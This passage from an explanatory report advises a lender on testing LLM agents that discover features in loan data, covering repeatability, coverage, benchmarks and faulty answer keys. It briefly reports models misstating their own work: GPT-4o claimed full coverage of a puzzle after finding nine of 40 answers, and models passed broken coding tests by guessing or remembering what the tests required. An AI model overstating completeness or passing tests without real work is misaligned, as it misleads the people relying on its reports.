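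Łabędzki and colleagues conclude that variation between runs in the same condition was a bigger problem than differences between conditions. In the median configuration, the standard deviation of the five scores was about 65 percent of their mean, while the extra tables and the clearer prompt changed the overall average by less than 0.02. Some runs achieved perfect answers, so noisy data can't explain the failures. In every condition, Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort scored above zero in exactly one of five runs.

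The conclusion is less convincing for the weaker signal. The average score fell 45 percent with that signal, from 0.409 to 0.225, but the simulation setup changed at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the fall the signal caused. A lender's analysts will have found the strong patterns in its data already, so the ones left to find are probably weak. The lender should therefore expect a typical configuration from this study to score closer to 0.225 than 0.409 on its data, and should test its own agent on planted features of different strengths.

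### A score that penalises variation

Łabędzki and colleagues combine accuracy and repeatability in a metric they call Business utility. It starts from the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. They convert the CV into a loss with a formula from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses:

L = 2.25 · CV^0.88

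In the original theory, 2.25 reflects that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and 0.88 makes each further unit of loss hurt slightly less. The term e^(−L) then turns the loss into a discount that is 1 when there is no variation and approaches 0 as variation grows. Multiplying by the mean gives

Business utility = mean · e^(−2.25 · CV^0.88)

The table applies the formula to two agents.

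| | Five scores | Mean | CV | Discount | Business utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Erratic agent | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

The erratic agent has the higher mean but about a third of the other agent's utility. In the study, GPT-5.4 xhigh had the highest utility, 0.695, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort with 0.353. The average utility over all configurations was 0.151, less than half of the average score.

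The metric is useful as a warning against judging an agent by its mean score, but its exact values deserve little weight. Its constants come from research on how people choose between gambles and haven't been shown to reflect what an unreliable agent costs a business. They also affect the ranking. GPT-5.2 xhigh has a much higher mean than Gemini 3.1 Pro high but ranks below it because its scores vary more. Judging by their average CVs, the two would probably swap places if the constant were 1 instead of 2.25.

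The penalty can also be too harsh. An agent that scored 0.25 in every run would have a utility of 0.25 and rank just above the erratic agent. Most users would prefer the erratic agent, because they could run it five times and take the majority answer, while repeating the steady agent would produce the same poor answer. If the erratic agent is right in 80 percent of runs, the majority would be right 94 percent of the time.

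Five runs are too few to measure variation well. An agent that fails completely in 20 percent of runs on average has a 33 percent chance of completing five runs without a failure, and would then score a perfect 1.0 instead of 0.24.

Finally, the formula is undefined when all five scores are zero, because the CV would involve dividing by zero. Łabędzki and colleagues set the CV to 0 in such cases, which treats total failure as perfect stability. GPT-5.4 mini at low effort scored above zero in only one of its 20 runs and had a mean of 0.003, yet its average discount was 0.754, almost as favourable as the 0.767 of GPT-5.4 xhigh. Its final utility is close to zero whatever the discount, but anyone who read only the stability column would be badly misled.

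The study sets no threshold for deployment and leaves open the question of what level of utility would be acceptable to managers. The lender should use separate pass marks for accuracy and repeatability.

### Comparing features with different names

Comparing the supply-chain agents' answers was easy because they chose from a fixed set of suppliers and products. A feature-discovery agent's answers are harder to compare because it invents its own feature names. *TabAgent* (Levy, Shlomov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts features from the logs of other AI agents. The researchers ran the extraction three times with Claude Opus on the same 29 tasks and got 22 features each time. Only 1.6 percent of the names appeared in all three runs, which probably means a single name out of more than 60. When they counted similar names and descriptions as matches, 72 to 95 percent of the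 features in one run had a match in another.

The higher figures are more informative than the 1.6 percent, but they come from a test that counted two features as a match if their wording was at least 50 percent similar, without checking whether their values were similar. For example, two runs could both propose "job stability" but calculate it in unrelated ways.

The lender can avoid this problem by comparing the features' values. It calculates every feature from both runs on the same 10,000 loans, then calculates the rank correlation for each pair of features, one from each run. A rank correlation compares the order in which two features put the loans, so it ignores differences of scale. The lender ignores the correlation's sign, because debt divided by income and income divided by debt contain the same information. A pair counts as a match if the correlation is at least 0.9, and each feature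 can match only one other.

| Run A | Run B | Rank correlation | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| debt_to_income | income_cover (income divided by debt) | −1.00 | Yes |
| recent_enquiries | credit_searches | 0.94 | Yes |
| log_loan_size | loan_band | 0.97 | Yes |
| job_stability (months in job) | job_stability (form fields completed) | 0.08 | No |

Comparing the features by name gives one match among seven different names, a Jaccard index of 0.14, and that match is wrong. Comparing them by values gives three matches among five different features, an index of 0.60. The 0.9 threshold is a judgement call, so the tester should repeat the count at 0.8 and 0.95 to see whether the result depends on it.

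Some features have no single counterpart in another run because that run splits the same information between two columns. To detect this, the tester can try to predict each of run A's features from all of run B's features together. The tester has to compare hypotheses part by part. If one run's hypothesis is that default risk jumps after 47 days without a payment and another's is that it jumps after 50, the two roughly agree. If one hypothesis is instead that the risk falls, they contradict each other, which is worse than a feature that appears in only one run.

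The choice of index also matters when lists have different lengths. Levy and colleagues ran their system with three models, which proposed 13, 21 and 11 features. Nine features appeared on all three lists. They report this as 69 percent agreement because they divide the nine by the 13 that GPT-5.4 proposed. But the lists contain 27 different features, so the Jaccard index across all three is only 0.33. A supplier that quotes an overlap figure should state what it divided by.

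Feature lists can also differ without much effect on applicants. The lender should train its default model once with each run's features, score the 40,000 validation loans, and count how many borrowers get a different decision. Retraining a model on the same features can also change a few decisions, so the lender should first measure how many change for that reason alone.

### Pool the runs

A lender can't defend a credit model whose features depend on which run it happened to keep. Variation between runs is still useful, because a search that takes a different route each time considers more possible features, while an agent that always proposes the same 15 will never find any others. Rabanser and colleagues accept that following the same steps each time may be less desirable in open-ended creative work. The lender can have both variety and repeatability by pooling many runs and requiring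 the pooled result to be repeatable.

Suppose the data contain 20 real features, and each run has a 30 percent chance of finding each one. The agent might also report any of 200 false features, each with a 2 percent chance per run. The table shows the average number of features kept under different rules, and roughly how well the results would agree if the lender repeated the whole procedure.

| Rule | Real features | False features | Jaccard index between two repeats |
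|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything from one run | 6.0 | 4.0 | 0.10 |
| Keep anything found in 10 runs | 19.4 | 36.6 | 0.30 |
| Keep what at least 2 of 10 runs found | 17.0 | 3.2 | 0.56 |
| Keep what at least 3 of 10 runs found | 12.3 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| Keep what at least 4 of 30 runs found | 19.8 | 0.6 | 0.93 |

Pooling the features from ten runs captures nearly all the real ones but also 37 false ones. Keeping only features that at least two runs found removes most of the false ones. With 30 runs, this procedure becomes highly repeatable, even though any two of the runs have little in common. Doing it twice takes 60 runs, which would cost about $36 with Codex or $250 with Claude Code at the median costs He and colleagues report for their own tasks.

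The calculation assumes that runs turn up false features independently. A chance pattern in the training loans breaks this assumption because every run can find it. The lender can reduce the problem by giving each run a different random half of the training loans, since a fluke in one half is often missing from another. The lender also has to count the candidates from every run when it corrects for multiple tests, so 30 runs that each try 200 features count as 6,000 tests.

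Lim and Yoon tested a different way of pooling. An existing method generates ten sets of features with GPT-3.5-Turbo and averages the resulting predictions. Lim and Yoon instead scored the sets for quality and either kept the best three or dropped the worst three. Their headline improvement of 10.52 percent is a rise in AUC from 0.523 to 0.578 on the German credit data, with only four labelled examples. It is the largest of 24 results, five of which were declines, and the AUC scores varied by at least 0.05 between repeats. They also appear to have judged quality using statistics from the whole dataset, which a user with four labelled loans would not have. The result weakly supports choosing among runs by quality, and is of little use in predicting what would happen for a lender with 120,000 training loans.

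### Agents that are consistently wrong

Riasat shows why repeatability can't replace the tests for whether features are real. In one task, three models had to pick 20 genes from a borderline group, and a standard statistical program supplied the reference answer. Each model gave the same list in all ten of its runs. Gemini 3's list matched the reference exactly, GPT-5.2's shared about five of the 20 genes (a Jaccard index of 0.14), and Claude Opus 4.5's shared none. An approver who saw only the agreement between runs would have rated the three models equally.

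In another task, Claude listed 20 gene names per run that were not in the table, and invented names recurred from run to run. It also scored zero on the simplest task, picking out genes below a fixed threshold, so the table may not have reached the model correctly. The experiment covers one dataset, and an agent with tools could sort and filter the table with a few lines of code. But a fault in the lender's own harness could produce errors that are just as consistent.

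The leaked count of calls from the collections department would probably appear in all 30 runs and pass every pooling rule. So would debt divided by income, even if the agent is only repeating prior knowledge about lending. Thirty runs of one model are therefore much weaker evidence than results from 30 independent analysts. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), which tested LLMs on a single data-analysis task, recommends using models from at least two providers. This helps reduce the influence of one model's habits, but two models can still rely on the same textbook knowledge and the same leaked column.

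### The test and its pass marks

Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for agents with more autonomy. If the lender's agent only makes suggestions, it needs no pass mark for repeatability, and the analysts may welcome the variety. The pass marks below are for features that will enter the default model, and they are again judgement calls. The number of runs depends on how much certainty the lender wants.

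| Check | Procedure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Identical runs | Run the agent repeatedly without changing anything. Compare the features by their values. | None; the result shows how many runs to pool |
| Pooled procedure | Carry out the whole pooled procedure three times from the start, clearing the agent's memory each time. | Average Jaccard index of at least 0.8 |
| Wording and layout | Repeat the pooled procedure with a reworded prompt, a different column order and different example loans. | At most 0.1 below the index for unchanged repeats |
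| Decisions | Train the default model on the features from each repeat and score the validation loans. | At most 1% of borrowers get a different decision, beyond what retraining alone changes |

If the pooled procedure fails, the lender can add runs or require more of them to agree. If only the test of wording and layout fails, more runs with the same prompt won't help. The lender should instead write several versions of the prompt and spread the pooled runs across them, so that the features found don't depend on a single phrasing.

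## Measure what the agent misses

The lender's list can leave out half of the relevant features even if every feature on it has an accurate name, holds up on new loans and turns up in each repeat of the search. Coverage is the share of the true, relevant features that the agent finds. The lender can't calculate it on real loans because it doesn't know how many such features exist. If the agent finds 15, the lender can't tell whether that is 15 out of 16 or 15 out of 60. The lender can't work this out from the default model's accuracy either, for the reasons given in the first section.

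The lender therefore has to write down what counts as relevant before it measures anything. It might decide that a feature is relevant if it changes the risk of default by at least two percentage points for at least 1,000 of the 200,000 past borrowers. It should then count three things separately, because an agent can do well on one and badly on another.

| Coverage of | What the lender counts | Example of a miss |
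|---|---|---|
| Causes | Sources of default risk for which the agent found at least one feature | Ten versions of debt divided by income, and nothing about job loss |
| Subgroups | Groups of borrowers whose own patterns the agent found | Irregular income is a bad sign in general but harmless for seasonal workers |
| Kinds of relationship | Thresholds, ratios, reversals and so on | Risk jumps once a borrower has used 90 percent of a credit card limit |

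### 351 planted causes

*Searching for What Matters*, the October 2026 paper that introduced HypAgent, measures coverage with a benchmark, OpenHypBench. It has 15 tasks, three each from census data, e-commerce, education, finance and health. For each task, the researchers took the column names and the spread of values from a public dataset and replaced the relationships between columns with new ones. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed all 351 causes. A hidden causal model then generated between one and ten million rows with 53 to 65 columns. Some columns are decoys, which correlate with a cause but don't affect the outcome.

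The agent gets only the table and the name of the outcome. Suppose it claims that using over 90 percent of a card limit raises the risk of default by six percentage points. The evaluator has the causal model, so it can test this with an experiment that a real lender couldn't run. It simulates 60,000 pairs of cases, sets card use low in one half of each pair and high in the other, regenerates everything that depends on card use, and compares the default rates. To pass, the claim must have the right direction, conditions and shape, and its size must be within 10 percent of the true effect. A claim of six points passes only if the true effect is between about 5.5 and 6.7 points. A claim that passes counts towards precision even if it doesn't match a planted cause. To measure coverage, a program picks out the claims that passed and resemble planted causes, and Claude Opus 4.8 decides whether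 they match.

All the LLM-based methods ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Method | Precision | Coverage | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypAgent | 0.47 | 0.51 | 45 |
| Claude Code | 0.31 | 0.39 | 55 |
| LLM given XGBoost's ranking of the columns | 0.20 | 0.40 | 13 |
| LLM that cannot run code | 0.18 | 0.33 | 12 |
| ReAct, a basic agent loop | 0.09 | 0.16 | 33 |
| Ranking columns by correlation | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1 |

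The best agent missed half of the causes, and more than half of its claims were false. The near-zero score for correlation is less informative because a plain ranking doesn't include the conditions and effect sizes that the evaluator requires.

The LLM without code saw column names, summaries and 1,000 sample rows and could test nothing, yet it found a third of the causes, about two-thirds as many as HypAgent. The benchmark's design may explain part of this, because the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 for causes that were plausible in each field and then had another Claude model look for them. Educated guesses would do worse on real loans if the missing causes are ones nobody expects. The researchers left tests with other companies' models to future work.

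HypAgent recovered 179 of the 351 causes and missed 172. In 53 of the misses, it never found a relevant variable. In the other 119 it found one, but it described the wrong form of relationship in 87 and got the size wrong in 32. In total, HypAgent found a relevant variable for 298 causes, or 85 percent.

Whether 85 or 51 percent is the better figure depends on the use. A lender that feeds columns into XGBoost loses little when the agent puts a threshold in the wrong place, because XGBoost looks for thresholds itself. But if the lender wants to state in a policy document that risk jumps at 90 percent of the card limit, a wrong form makes the finding useless. The strict 10 percent tolerance makes a limited difference, because accepting effects of any size would have raised coverage to 60 percent at most.

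### Coverage by kind of relationship

OpenHypBench contains seven kinds of relationship, and the methods did much better on some than on others. The examples below are for the lender.

| Kind | Planted | Example | How well the methods found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived feature | 50 | Debt divided by income | Well: 58–84% for the stronger methods |
| Mediation | 49 | Job loss leads to card debt, which leads to default | Moderately, by the agents |
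| U-shape or band | 47 | Very small and very large loans are both risky | Varied widely between methods |
| Interaction reversal | 71 | A long loan term lowers risk for employees and raises it for the self-employed | Varied widely between methods |
| Threshold | 30 | Risk jumps at 90 percent of a card limit | Poorly, by every method |
| Subgroup only | 57 | Irregular income matters only for people who rent | Poorly |
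| Simpson's reversal | 47 | Large loans default less overall, but more within each income band | Poorly |

The Simpson's reversal in the last row happens because the lender gives large loans mainly to people with high incomes. An agent that looks only at the overall pattern will report the wrong direction.

HypAgent had the highest coverage on five of the seven kinds. The LLM with XGBoost's ranking did best on U-shapes, and the LLM without code did best on thresholds. Ratios and other derived features are the easiest kind to find, and they are also what tabular agents mostly produce. If a supplier tests its agent only on ratios, the coverage figure it reports won't measure how well the agent finds subgroups.

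HypAgent's F1 score, which combines precision and coverage, rose from 0.44 with 10,000 rows to 0.61 with ten million, but fell from 0.61 to 0.45 when the number of columns doubled from 50 to 100. That drop is about as large as the gain from a thousandfold increase in rows. A lender that plans to buy another 60 columns from a credit bureau should repeat its coverage test afterwards.

### Searching what the accepted features leave unexplained

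When one cause is strong, an agent can keep finding versions of it. For example, if debt divided by income is the best predictor of default, the agent will keep finding variants such as monthly payments divided by salary. To avoid this, HypAgent fits a simple linear model to the outcome after each accepted hypothesis, using all the variables in the accepted hypotheses. In the next round, it searches the model's errors, which are what that model leaves unexplained.

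Suppose the linear model gives a borrower a 20 percent risk of default. With default coded as 1 and repayment as 0, the remaining error is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if the borrower defaulted and 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 if the borrower repaid. Monthly payments divided by salary will now look useless for predicting this error, because the average error is close to zero at every level of that ratio. A pattern that has nothing to do with debt will still show up in the errors.

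In each round the LLM proposes six variables to investigate. HypAgent sorts a sample of 1,000 rows into groups by each variable T and calculates

s(T) = variance of the group averages of the error / total variance of the error

This is the share of the unexplained variation that T accounts for. HypAgent drops variables below 0.02 and selects the one with the highest score. The LLM then writes code to examine that variable in the full dataset and turn it into a precise hypothesis. The search stops when none of the six reaches 0.02.

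The researchers switched off one step at a time.

| Version | Precision | Coverage | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HypAgent | 0.47 | 0.51 | |
| Without subtracting what is explained | 0.32 | 0.39 | 69% more duplicates |
| Without scoring the candidates first | 0.39 | 0.38 | A poorer direction in 26% of cases |
| Without examining the chosen variable further | 0.16 | 0.15 | 59% more unsupported hypotheses |

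If the agent accepts a variable that is only correlated with the real cause, subtraction also removes much of the real cause's signal, and later rounds may never find that cause. The lender can still use subtraction with almost any harness by having the agent explain the errors of the lender's current default model instead of the raw defaults.

### A habit of simple formulas

*Large Language Models Engineer Too Many Simple Features for Tabular Data* (Küken, Purucker and Hutter, 2024) shows that an LLM can neglect most of the operations available to it. The researchers had four models build features for 27 datasets using 21 operations, which ranged from addition to grouping, such as averaging applicants' incomes by occupation. They compared the models' choices with those of OpenFE, a conventional tool that tries all the combinations and keeps the best. GPT-4o-mini made 94 percent of its features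 with five operations, four of them basic arithmetic, while OpenFE used ten operations for 90 percent of its features. On average, GPT-4o-mini's features lowered AUC by 0.5 percent, and OpenFE's raised it by 0.6 percent.

The data from Küken and colleagues only weakly support their conclusion that the bias hurts predictions. The two small open models were less biased, and their features led to slightly better predictions than adding none, but four models are too few to establish a link between bias and prediction quality. When the researchers looked at the datasets with the largest gains and losses, no particular operation stood out.

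All four models are now obsolete, but later studies found the same tendency. In *LLM-ML Teaming* (2025), complex operations made up 19.9 percent of an LLM's choices, and a prompt that called for variety raised their share to 37.6 percent. That study found no evidence that simple operations made predictions worse. In *Tabular Feature Discovery With Reasoning Type Exploration* (2025), Han, Park and Lee report that LLM methods often produce simple or repetitive features, and that prompting for several types of reasoning gave more varied ones. *Feature Generation Using LLMs* (2026) found that a small model overused one operation, and suggests listing the permitted operations in the prompt. It is unclear how strong the tendency is in the largest models of 2026. The lender can measure it in its own agent by counting the operations in the log, which takes an analyst about an hour.

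### When several explanations fit the same data

Suppose defaults rise in the seventh month of a loan. Introductory interest rates end then, but so do many probationary job contracts, and the loan records may fit both explanations equally well. An agent that reports only one has missed a plausible explanation, even if its claim fits every loan record.

In *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether LLMs can list every explanation that fits a set of observations, using puzzles small enough for a program to work out the complete list. In one puzzle, the model is told which parts of a system react when one part is disturbed, and has to propose every causal diagram that would produce those reactions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, all from mid-2025, were almost perfect on the smaller puzzles. When 160 diagrams were valid, the models proposed only valid ones but found just 58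 to 72 percent of them. In another puzzle, with 125 valid arrangements of blocks, they found 65 to 79 percent. The rest of their answers were repeats.

In the hardest puzzle, which used logical formulas with two yes-or-no inputs, none of the seven models tested found a valid formula with four or five operators. This result is less worrying than it seems because two such inputs allow only 16 different rules, so most of the long formulas behave exactly like shorter ones. Formulas that behave the same may describe different biological mechanisms, but for a lender they would be the same feature.

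Drawing more samples did not reliably help. If explanation i has probability pᵢ of appearing in one sample, and there are M valid explanations, the expected coverage after N samples is

(1/M) · Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N]

Suppose there are 100 valid explanations, and the model gives ten of them 99 percent of the probability between them. After 100 samples it will have found about 11 of the 100, and after 1,000 samples about 20. This limits what can be found by pooling runs, as described in the previous section. Thirty runs will collect the features that each run has a fair chance of finding, but hardly any that the agent almost never proposes.

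A better remedy is to have different runs search different parts of the space. Chen and colleagues prompted the models for formulas of each length in turn, and Grok 4's coverage of long formulas rose from 0 to 17 percent. Overall coverage improved for four of the seven models, but DeepSeek-R1's fell from 26 to 6 percent, so the method needs testing with the model the lender will use. The lender could devote some runs only to thresholds, others to reversals, and others to self-employed borrowers.

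An agent can't reliably judge whether it has finished. On a puzzle with 40 valid formulas, GPT-4o claimed to have covered all the possibilities after finding nine. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped at 23 and Grok 4 at 22 because they judged that to be enough.

### Plant signals in the lender's own loans

The lender can measure coverage by adding patterns to a copy of its own data. Suppose 2,000 past borrowers are seasonal workers with loans above three months' income, and 100 of them (5 percent) defaulted. A tester picks 60 of the repaid loans in this group at random and marks them as defaults, which raises the default rate to 8 percent. The copy still has all the real patterns and noise, plus one pattern that the tester knows about.

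The tester adds, say, 20 such signals, runs the full pooled procedure on the altered copy, and matches the agent's features to the planted ones by their values. Someone who had no part in writing the prompts should choose the signals, including some that couldn't be predicted from a lending textbook. The tester also runs the agent on the unaltered loans. A planted signal that the agent reports there too doesn't count, because the agent either guessed it or found something similar in the real data.

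Some planted signals may be impossible to find. A group of 200 borrowers has about 120 loans in the training data. At a default rate of 5 percent, 6 of those loans would default, and at 8 percent, about 10, a difference that chance alone often produces. Before the agent runs, a statistician who knows where each signal is should check that it is detectable, and the tester should leave out any that aren't. The lender should keep a list of the excluded signals, because they show what no one could find in its data.

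If the agent finds 18 of 20 signals, its coverage is 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 70 to 97 percent. If those 20 signals are split evenly among five kinds, there are only four of each, and finding all four is still compatible with a true coverage of 51 percent for that kind. The lender therefore needs about 20 signals of every kind that matters, which it can spread over several copies of the loan data. Suppose it plants 100 signals, and the agent finds 75 of the 80 ratios, thresholds, U-shapes and reversals but only 7 of the 20 signals in small groups. The agent's overall coverage is then 82 percent, even though it misses most of the signals in small groups.

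The cover-letter study described earlier ran the same kind of test on features from text. One method tracked 16 planted signals and another tracked 13. In either case, the result holds only for the kinds of signal that someone thought to plant, at the strengths they chose.

### Estimate what no run has found

The second method needs no planted signals. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second. Two runs of the agent can serve as the two catches.

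Suppose run A finds 20 true features and run B finds 18, with 12 in both. Run B therefore found 12 of A's 20, or 60 percent. If it also found 60 percent of all the true features, there must be 18/0.6 = 30 of them. In general,

estimated total = (features in A × features in B) / features in both

Together, the runs have found 20 + 18 − 12 = 26 different features, which leaves an estimated four that neither found. The numbers are small, so a 95 percent interval for the total extends from the 26 already seen to about 35. The lender must count only features that passed the tests on held-out loans, because false features rarely appear in both runs and including them would make the estimate far too high.

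With many runs, a better formula uses the features that appeared only once or twice. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, use it to estimate how many useful prompt instructions their search hasn't yet found. If f₁ features appeared in exactly one run and f₂ in exactly two, the estimated number still unseen is

f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1))

If ten runs find 45 true features, 12 of them once and 8 of them twice, the estimated number of true features missed is 12 × 11 / 18, or about seven. Spangher and colleagues treat this estimate as a minimum and note that it covers only features their search methods could have found.

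The same caution applies even more to two runs of one agent. *Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* lists the assumptions behind the two-catch formula, including that the catches are independent and every member of the population is equally easy to catch. Runs of one model break both assumptions, because they tend to find the same easy features and miss the same hard ones. Suppose the loans contain 40 true features. Each run has an 80 percent chance of finding each of 20 easy ones and a 10 percent chance of finding each of 20 hard ones. On average, a run finds 18 features and two runs share 13, so the formula gives 18 × 18 / 13, or about 25. Together the two runs find 23, so the lender concludes that two features are missing instead of the actual 17.

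An estimate based on repeated runs can leave out many real security flaws. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical runs of an agent, using GPT-5 mini, on an old version of the image-processing library Pillow. Each run reported between 125 and 147 findings. Together they reported 243, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one. The estimated total that this set-up could reach was 302. Developers later disclosed 21 real vulnerabilities in that version, but an earlier filtering step had passed only five of them to the agent, so more runs could not have found the other 16. *PROBE* (2026) likewise distinguishes all the software bugs that exist from the findings an agent can reach, which include false ones.

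A second run may share the first run's errors even if it uses another company's model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Neither study involved feature discovery, but their results make it unsafe to assume that two models' errors are independent.

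Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they estimate cases of a disease from hospital and laboratory records, since the same doctors often report to both. A review of French health databases, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, explains that this makes the estimate too low and recommends using at least three sources. The lender could compare the agent's features with those from a conventional tool such as OpenFE and with a list from loan officers who haven't seen either. If the loan officers name ten patterns that hold up in the data and the agent found four of them, its coverage is probably well below the estimate from its own repeated runs.

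A high estimate of unseen features is therefore good evidence that the search is incomplete, but a low estimate shows only that the agent has few new features left to propose.

### More findings or fewer mistakes

The lender can usually raise coverage by lowering the bar for what the agent reports, but this also lets in more false features. To decide whether the trade is worthwhile, the lender should look at the precision of the additional features, not of the whole list. Suppose a strict setting reports 14 features, of which 12 are true, and a loose one reports those 14 and 20 more, of which 5 are true. The precision of the loose list is 50 percent, but that of the 20 additional features is only 25 percent.

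In the earlier cost calculation, suggesting features to analysts was worthwhile above about 9 percent, and adopting them without review was worthwhile above 90 percent. The extra 20 features are therefore well worth suggesting but very poor candidates for automatic adoption. One run can serve both purposes if the harness gives analysts the loose list and sends only the strict list to review.

Better searching can raise both coverage and precision, as HypAgent did by examining each variable more closely. A lender whose agent scores low on both should fix the harness before debating the threshold for accepting features. But searching many small groups requires many more tests, so the correction for multiple testing becomes stricter and some real features will fail it.

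### Small groups

Suppose 10 percent of all borrowers default, but only 2 percent of the 2,000 seasonal workers do. Under the current model, the lender refuses many seasonal workers because their income was low last month. A feature that identified seasonal workers would let the lender approve thousands more good applicants over the years. Without that feature, these applicants borrow from a more expensive lender or go without the car they need to get to work.

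An agent that looks for the largest improvement will pass over this group. Membership in it explains less than 0.1 percent of the variation in defaults, and HypAgent's cut-off is 2 percent. Even if half of the seasonal workers defaulted, membership would explain only 1.7 percent. By the paper's formula, a yes-or-no column marking the group would also fail HypAgent's final check. That check multiplies a variable's effect by the distance between its 10th and 90th percentiles, which is zero for a column that is 0 for 99 percent of borrowers. The group could still enter as a condition on another variable, but only if the agent chose that variable first. These cut-offs keep out noise and are reasonable for finding the main causes of an outcome, but they make HypAgent a poor choice for finding what is different about 1 percent of people.

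In medicine, the agent may miss a feature that identifies patients with a rare condition that makes a standard drug dangerous. The average benefit across all patients looks the same with or without the feature, but all the harm from missing it falls on those patients.

Before the search, the lender should name the groups it cares about, including legally protected groups where it has the data. It should then run the agent separately on each group's loans, with cut-offs suited to the smaller samples. Loan officers who deal with these borrowers can suggest patterns that the records are too sparse to reveal.

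The pass marks below are for an agent whose features will enter the default model. Like the earlier ones, they are judgement calls.

| Check | Procedure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Planted signals | Plant 100 detectable signals across five copies of the loans and run the pooled procedure on each. | At least 80 found |
| Each kind of relationship | Count the same signals by kind, with 20 of each. | At least 14 of 20 |
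| Small groups | Make one of the kinds a pattern that holds only in groups of 1–2 percent of borrowers. | At least 14 of 20, on its own |
| Unseen features | Compare the agent's true features with a conventional tool's and with the loan officers' list. | The agent found at least 70% of what the other two found |

If an agent fails only on small groups, the lender can still use its features for everyone else. But the lender then knows that its model describes applicants in those groups badly, so it should have a loan officer decide their borderline applications instead of relying on the score.

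## What a published benchmark score can tell a buyer

Suppliers will seldom have results for loans like the lender's. They are more likely to advertise that their agent scored, say, 85 percent on a well-known benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method that lets people compare systems. The score may be accurate and still be a poor guide to how the agent will perform on the lender's own data. A buyer who relies on it is assuming five things:

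- The benchmark measures what the lender needs.
- Its answers and scoring are right.
- The model did not see the answers during training.
- The supplier tested the same model and harness that it is selling.
- The lender's data resemble the benchmark's data.

If the lender is 80 percent sure of each of the five assumptions, and the assumptions are independent, it can be only 33 percent sure that all of them hold.

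### What the benchmark measures

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences, none later than 2024, to see whether each had construct validity. A benchmark has construct validity if its scores are good evidence for the claims people make from them. Only 53.4 percent of the papers offered any evidence of this. 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

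Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model will perform on larger numbers. Similarly, a good score on a benchmark of tidy tables with ten well-described columns may not predict how well an agent will perform on the lender's 60 columns, some of which only one retired employee could explain.

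*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks from social science. Benchmarks that claim to measure the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and those results should be distinguishable from the results of benchmarks for other abilities (discriminant validity). If a supplier quotes a coverage score from a benchmark that ranks agents in the same order as a general coding test, the score may mostly reflect coding skill.

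A lender can't run these checks on its own, but it can read the benchmark's tasks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, recommends inspecting test items by hand where possible. An analyst can read 20 tasks in an afternoon and will usually see whether solving them is relevant to finding features in loan records.

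### Wrong answers in the answer key

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI coding. In each of its 500 problems, a model must fix a real bug in an open-source Python project, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. Three software engineers checked each problem before the benchmark's release in 2024.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4 percent had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. One problem's hidden tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

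The 59.4 percent fault rate applies only to the problems OpenAI checked, which it picked from those its model often failed. It found 82 faulty problems. If the other 418 were all sound, about 16 percent of the benchmark would be faulty, and a model with no inside knowledge could score at most about 84 percent. The best published score was already 80.9 percent, which left little room to tell the top models apart.

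OpenAI advised developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that engineers judged 34.1 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken, while a separate review by AI agents under human supervision found 27.4 percent. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent are broken. The best models passed 80.3 percent of the tasks. If only 70 percent are sound, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those had tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass, and in others the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. Broken tasks can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, so a buyer can't correct for them by adding a few points.

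Answer keys are harder to write for data analysis than for code, because a dataset can contain many true findings. If the key lists only the finding that a published study reported, an agent loses marks for discovering a different true one. OpenHypBench, the benchmark with 351 planted causes, avoids this problem by testing each claim against the model that generated the data.

### LLMs as judges

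Researchers often have another LLM mark free-text answers. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 11 benchmarks for research agents, uses this method for six of them. One of the six is DiscoveryBench, which tests whether an agent can find and verify hypotheses in a dataset.

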